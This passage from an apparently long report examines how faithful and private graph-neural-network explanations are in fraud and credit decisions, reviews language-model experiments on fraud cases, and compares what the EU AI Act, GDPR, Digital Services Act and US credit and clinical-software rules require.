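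Nguyen (2025) gives explanations even more importance in *Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks*, presenting the GNN's causal explanations as the main advantage of the work. XGBoost, a common method that adds up many small decision trees, detected fraud better than the GNN. "Causal" here means Granger-causal, which requires only that knowing one thing helps to predict another, so the explanation identifies useful evidence and not necessarily a cause of fraud. A bank that chose the GNN for its explanations would make more mistakes about its customers, and perhaps only its staff would see the explanations.

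### A coherent reason for the wrong decision

Sharma (July 2026) measured decisions made by a language model instead of a person. The study used 6.4 million synthetic transactions, of which 0.13% were fraudulent. Its detector was XGBoost, not a GNN, with extra features calculated from the graph of accounts, such as how many different people had paid the recipient.

Sharma first had to remove the sender's balances, which gave the detector a shortcut. Because of a quirk of the simulator, they matched the amount almost exactly in 99% of frauds but in only 21% of honest transactions. With the balances included, the detector had an average precision of 0.998, where 1 means that it ranks every fraud above every honest transaction. Without them, the average precision fell to 0.768.

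Adding the graph features did not improve this result (0.761 with them). But they did help detect fraud rings that Sharma had planted in the data. The detector with graph features found all 39 test transactions from the rings, while the one without them found 30. However, transactions from the same ring could appear in both the training and the test data, so the experiment does not show that the detector would recognise a new ring.

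The language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then classified 60 cases with uncertain detector scores, half of them fraudulent. It could look up the transaction, the detector's score with a SHAP explanation, the accounts' links and the most similar past cases. It classified 39 cases correctly (65.0%). Labelling a case as fraud whenever its detector score was at least 0.5 gave 43 correct classifications (71.7%). The two methods disagreed in eight cases, and the language model was wrong in six of them. With so few disagreements, the difference could easily be due to chance.

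The written reasons are more worrying than the scores, because the language model often gave coherent reasons for changing a correct decision into a wrong one. In one case, the recipient's account had received money from nine different senders, and the detector put the probability of fraud at 0.677. The language model mentioned the nine senders but wrongly classified the transaction as legitimate because it was closer to an honest past case than to any fraudulent one. Sharma used the saved record to find the cause of the error, so the record was useful for an audit. Sharma did not test whether a human analyst would have noticed the error.

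### Reports that start from the verdict

In *FRACTION* (Soh, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a language model receives a case already labelled "risky" or "not risky" and writes a report explaining the label to human reviewers. The model does not decide the label itself. It first sees a short extract from each neighbour's record, for up to 100 neighbours per type of link, and can then select which records to open.

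Another language model, GPT-5.5, scored reports on 400 cases from each of three datasets. Scores run from 1 to 5, and a report needs at least 3 to pass. The third dataset comes from a commercial advertising platform and links companies that share identity details, such as their business registration.

| Data | FRACTION, score | Best other method, score | FRACTION, passed (%) | Best other method, passed (%) |
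|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 3.71 | 2.69 | 92 | 37 |
| Amazon video reviews | 4.17 | 2.56 | 99 | 24 |
| Advertisers | 4.10 | 3.03 | 94 | 46 |

These gains are large, but FRACTION had an advantage because Soh and colleagues trained it on example reports that GPT-5.5 had already selected using the judge's criteria. They compared the judge's scores with people's scores on only 20 reports from each of the two review datasets. The rank correlation was 0.72 for Yelp and 0.46 for Amazon. They report no such check for the advertisers.

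The largest part of the score is for "faithfulness", by which Soh and colleagues mean that the records support the report's claims. A report can meet this standard without identifying anything the detector used. Another part of the score rewards agreement with the label. If the label is wrong, a report that disputes it would lose points, while a report that supports it with true but irrelevant facts could score well. Such a report could make matters worse for an honest company that was wrongly flagged, because a reviewer would see a well-documented case against it. A simple test would be to give FRACTION wrong labels and count how often its reports dispute them.

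None of these four studies measured whether explanations helped human investigators make better decisions. xFraud and SEFraud measured agreement with people's expectations, and FRACTION measured the quality of the reports. In Sharma's experiment, which came closest, the investigator did slightly worse than the score alone.

### The neighbour's privacy

To challenge a flag, a bank customer needs to know which link caused it. But telling the customer "we froze your account because you paid Mr Smith, whom we suspect of fraud" discloses a suspicion about Mr Smith that may be wrong. An explanation that includes links two steps away in the graph could also reveal whom Mr Smith has paid. If the bank says only that one of the customer's contacts is suspicious, the customer cannot show that the payment had an innocent purpose, such as rent.

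In Yao and Zhao (2026), in *Where Privacy Belongs*, the researchers measured what it costs to hide links in counterfactual explanations. Their method relies on differential privacy, which limits how much any single link can affect what the program releases. If two graphs $G$ and $G'$ differ by one link, every possible explanation $S$ must satisfy

$$P(S \mid G) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P(S \mid G')$$

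A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. The program lists possible explanations using only public information, then picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon u/2}$. The usefulness $u$ is 0 for an explanation that does not change the label and 0.96 for one that changes it by deleting a single real link. The useful explanation is about 47 times as likely to be picked as the useless one when $\varepsilon = 8$, but only 1.6 times as likely when $\varepsilon = 1$.

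Yao and Zhao ran their main tests on Cora and CiteSeer, two networks of academic papers. The table shows how often the explanation actually changed the label at $\varepsilon = 8$. Borderline nodes are those for which the graph neural network's predictions were least certain. Without privacy, an ordinary counterfactual method succeeded on all of them.

| Data | Links already public (%) | Borderline nodes, best explanation on the list (%) | Borderline nodes, random choice (%) | Typical nodes, random choice (%) |
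|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 50 | 50 | 48 | 14 |
| Cora | 70 | 63 | 61 | 21 |
| CiteSeer | 50 | 37 | 35 | 14 |
| CiteSeer | 70 | 57 | 53 | 22 |

Yao and Zhao emphasise that the random choice itself loses little, keeping 83–97% of what the list allows. But the list allows much less than an ordinary method does, because it can include only links from a public version of the graph. With half of Cora's links public, about half of the people in borderline cases would receive an explanation that does not work, without warning, because the program almost never returns a blank.

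The obvious alternative is to add noise to the graph before explaining it. On Cora, this changed the network's prediction for 60% of the borderline nodes before the explainer ran, and 37% of the explanations worked only on the noisy graph. The other 63% were valid, which is more than Yao and Zhao's method achieved with half of the links public. But when they limited both approaches to the same list, the noisy graph produced no valid explanations.

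The formal guarantee is loose, since with $\varepsilon = 8$ a single link may change an explanation's probability by a factor of almost 3,000. The protection was much better in tests, where the largest factor was 35. The strongest possible attack guessed whether a link existed with an average AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance, and an AUC of 0.59 in the worst case. The guarantee weakens with every further explanation, because the values of $\varepsilon$ add up.

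This kind of protection does not suit a bank very well. The method needs part of the graph to be public, but payments are private. It also hides only the links and treats the nodes' features as public. A flagged customer already knows whom she has paid, but she would learn from the explanation that the bank suspects Mr Smith. If the bank stores that suspicion as a feature, the method does not hide it.

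A detailed explanation may also help fraudsters avoid detection. This gives a bank another reason to limit what it tells a flagged customer, whatever right to an explanation the law gives her. It is a weaker reason to withhold the explanation from an independent reviewer, who could check the evidence about Mr Smith without passing it on.

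## For which decisions do these doubts weigh most, and what does the law require?

An unfaithful explanation does little damage if a laboratory experiment will soon expose it, but much more if a customer has no other information to use when she contests a frozen account. Four tests help to identify the decisions that depend most on a faithful explanation.

### Four tests

The first test is whether someone can check the output, using evidence from outside the network, before it does harm. A chemist can test a compound on bacteria, but an analyst who rereads the links that produced a fraud score is mostly looking at the same evidence again. A bank that reviews its fraud holds after a week also fails this test, even if the reviews are excellent, because they come too late.

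The next factor is whether the organisation can reverse the decision and its consequences. A bank can lift a hold on an account in a minute, but that does not help a tenant who has already missed the rent because of it. Someone must also discover the mistake, and some mistakes produce no evidence. If a bank refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, the bank never sees the repayments that would have shown the refusal was wrong.

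These doubts also weigh more when the affected person has to contest the decision herself. A company running a drug trial has its own reasons to look for scoring errors, but a bank has less reason to look for customers it has wrongly flagged. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge errors if they cannot see why an algorithm reached a decision. Austria's social affairs ministry similarly writes in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. A customer can sometimes win without an explanation, for example by proving her income, but if she was flagged because of someone else's account, she may not know what to prove.

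The last test is whether a hidden shortcut could affect many people at once. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all three will refuse one good applicant in 8,000, but if they all buy the same score, all three will refuse one in 20. Explaining a single case is unlikely to expose the shortcut, because each refusal may look reasonable on its own.

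### Six decisions compared

The ratings in this table rest on the author's own reasoning and assume a typical use of each system. The last column rates how much depends on the explanation, not how bad the worst outcome could be.

| Decision | Can someone check it before harm? | Is it reversible? | Must the person contest it? | Could a shortcut affect many? | Weight of the doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
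| Drug-candidate screening | Yes, in the laboratory | Mostly; chemists can return to a rejected compound | No | Yes, but mainly through missed drugs | Low |
| Biopsy scoring in a trial | Yes, a pathologist can read the slide | Partly; a patient may lose a place in the trial | Rarely | Yes, throughout the trial | Moderate |
| Individual risk prediction | Partly; some outcomes take years to appear | Depends on the treatment | Sometimes | Yes | Moderate to high |
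| Fraud hold | Often, but the bank may act first | The hold is; a missed payment may not be | Yes | Yes | High |
| Account removal | Often, but the platform may act first | The account is; lost income may not be | Yes | Yes | High |
| Credit refusal | Partly; nobody sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid | Partly; a later loan may come too late | Yes | Yes, especially with a shared score | High |

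A shortcut could affect many people in all six cases, so this test does little to rank them, but it does affect the choice of remedy. An organisation that fears a shortcut needs more than a better explanation for each person. It should test the network on altered data, compare its effects on different groups and, if possible, inspect its internals.

The ratings can also change with the procedure. If a bank phones a customer before freezing her account, it gets an independent check and she can object before any harm is done. The call may protect her better than a more faithful explanation after the freeze.

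### What the EU's AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act places most of its demands on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) describe two routes into this category. One is for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices. The other is for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

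Three articles deal with explanation, and each has a different audience.

*Article 13* requires a system's provider, usually its developer, to make the system transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply clear instructions. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, explanation methods can help providers comply, but the article does not prescribe one.

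Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to stay alert to their tendency to rely on it too much.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, as published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, and EU or national law can restrict it. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

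Duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, partly because technical standards were delayed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then.

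The date when Article 86 takes effect is less clear. Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list it among the postponed provisions, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III uses as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The right will probably have little practical effect before then, although a court could read the text differently.

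If a private bank starts using a credit-scoring GNN before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. A GNN's scores can change a great deal while its design stays the same, because the graph changes whenever customers make payments. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

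### Credit is covered, but most fraud detection is not

The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk because it determines access to money, housing and other essential services, and can perpetuate discrimination (recital 58). According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft guidelines state that human involvement does not change a system's classification, so a bank cannot avoid the high-risk classification by having an employee make the final decision.

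Annex III makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. According to the draft guidelines, as summarised in Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*, the exception applies when fraud detection is the system's main intended purpose. Systems for detecting money laundering are also normally outside Annex III, unless they are also intended for credit scoring. Article 86 therefore does not cover an ordinary fraud hold, even though the customer may lose access to all her money.

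The line between fraud detection and credit scoring can be hard to draw. ICBC's fraud detector, for example, flagged a customer partly for reasons that suggested she might be unable to repay. If an EU bank used such a system to refuse loans, it could argue that the system's main purpose was fraud detection, while the applicant could argue that it was credit scoring.

The AI Act treats fraud detection in public benefits differently from fraud detection in banking. The AI Act Service Desk gives the example of a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud. It considers the system high-risk, even though a case handler then investigates, because a flag can delay or suspend the benefit. A bank's fraud hold can also delay access to money, so the difference reflects the Act's categories more than the harm to the person.

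A medical device usually counts as high-risk under Annex I, provided it needs an outside safety assessment. Articles 13 and 14 will then apply, but Article 86 will not unless the system also has a use listed in Annex III. A patient would normally have no right under Article 86 if a network predicts her risk for her doctor, but she could have one if it determines her eligibility for a public healthcare service.

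| Decision | High-risk under the AI Act? | Does Article 86 reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-candidate screening | No, if only for research | No |
| Biopsy scoring | If it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | Normally no |
| Individual risk prediction | If it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, or has an Annex III use | Only for an Annex III use |
| Fraud hold | Normally no | No |
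| Account removal | Not a listed use | No |
| Credit refusal | Yes | Yes, where no other EU law gives the same right |

The Commission may reduce the duties for medical devices before they take effect. The Omnibus allows it to limit Articles 13 and 14, among others, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

### The ruling on a refused phone contract

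The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, fills some of these gaps. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment.

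The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not understand them. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but "actually applied" means the explanation must also be faithful to the model. If GNNExplainer lists different edges each time it runs with a new seed, a bank would struggle to show that any one list meets the standard. A counterfactual is easier to test because the bank can change the data and run the network again. In a graph, however, the change may be to someone else's data, such as a guarantor's debts.

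The Court also ruled that if a company says disclosure would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The same procedure could cover a bank's suspicion about one of the customer's contacts.

AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR right takes precedence over Article 86, which then matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. That leaves mainly decisions with real human involvement, because the GDPR right applies only to solely automated ones. The GDPR right could cover an automated fraud hold, which Article 86 does not, but national law may restrict that right, for instance to protect a money-laundering investigation.

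From 20 November 2026, a separate EU directive entitles consumer borrowers to a clear explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically. The GDPR could also change, but the proposed amendments were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Account removals

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024 and was still in force in early 2026. Article 17 requires online services that store users' content to give a statement of reasons when they suspend or close an account because of illegal content or a breach of their terms. The statement must include the facts the service relied on, the law or term the user broke, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. It must be specific enough for the user to appeal effectively. Larger platforms must also have qualified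 staff supervise how complaints are handled, and cannot rely on automated means alone.

A list of edges could supply some of the facts, such as "your account shares a device with 30 accounts we have removed", and the owner could reply that it was a library computer. But the list would not show which term she had broken. The duty to give reasons also has an exception for deceptive commercial content sent in large volumes, so a platform that mistakes her for a spammer may give her none.

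### US rules on credit and clinical software

As of early 2026, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The regulation makes no exception for models the lender does not understand.

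The commentary also suggests a way to choose the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, then reports the largest shortfalls. Suppose those applicants averaged 20 points for income, 15 for existing debts and 10 for their guarantor's record. If a rejected applicant scored 19, 14 and 2, the lender would tell her that the main reason was her guarantor's record.

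This method assumes that each factor has its own points. An additive model such as GNAN comes close to this if the lender adds up the contributions by feature, but an ordinary GNN has no such points. A lender could use Shapley values instead if it could show that they accurately identify the factors behind the score. It would also have to translate edges into reasons, since an applicant wouldn't understand "edge 4,127".

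The commentary also does not require the lender to explain in the notice how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Listing "guarantor's record" could therefore be enough, even if she cannot tell what was wrong with the record.

Under a US law passed in 2016, software that supports clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions, two of which are especially relevant to GNNs. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, so tools that score biopsies or read electrocardiograms do not qualify for the exemption. Clinicians must also be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

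A network that predicts hip replacement from medical records might satisfy the condition about images, so its status would partly depend on whether clinicians could review the basis for its predictions. The FDA's nonbinding guidance on the subject, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the evidence that it works, none of which a list of edges provides.

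The condition also creates a bad incentive, because a convincing but unfaithful explanation could help a developer argue that clinicians can review the software themselves, and so avoid the FDA's review. But clinicians shown heat maps from biased models still made many more mistakes than they did without AI.

### Would a list of important edges be enough?

The last column of this table is the author's reading of the legal texts. It assumes that the list is faithful to the network.

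| Rule | Who receives the information? | Is a list of edges enough? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | No; it also needs instructions and information on accuracy and limits |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The staff who oversee the system | No; they must also be able to recognise errors and override the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person | Probably not; she must also learn what role the system played |
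| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The affected person | Probably not; a tested counterfactual in plain language comes closer |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | The account holder | No, but it could supply some of the facts |
| US credit notice | The applicant | Only after translation into accurate, specific reasons |
| US exemption for clinical software | The clinician | Probably not; edges alone do not give the basis for the recommendation |

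### Does the law require anyone to look inside?

None of these laws requires a developer to find out how a network computes its output, as MINAR did when it recovered the rule for shortest paths. Rudin proposes requiring a readable model where one would be equally accurate, but these laws don't require that either.

However, some authorities can demand access. Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can request a high-risk system's source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. For medical devices, the outside body that assesses the product can request the trained model and its parameters as a last resort. Credit-scoring developers assess their own compliance, so no outsider has to examine the weights before a bank uses the system. The Digital Services Act lets the Commission order the largest platforms to provide access to their algorithms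 and explain them.

The Omnibus also makes it easier to look for shortcuts that harm particular groups. It allows the providers and deployers of any AI system to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. A bank could therefore test whether its fraud detector treats a religious minority differently, although the new provision does not require this test for systems outside the high-risk category.

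Source code alone would reveal little about a GNN's decisions. The code specifies the layers and the training procedure, but the rule the network learned is in its weights. To reproduce a decision, an authority would need the code, the weights and the graph as it was that day, including the records of people who never applied for the loan.
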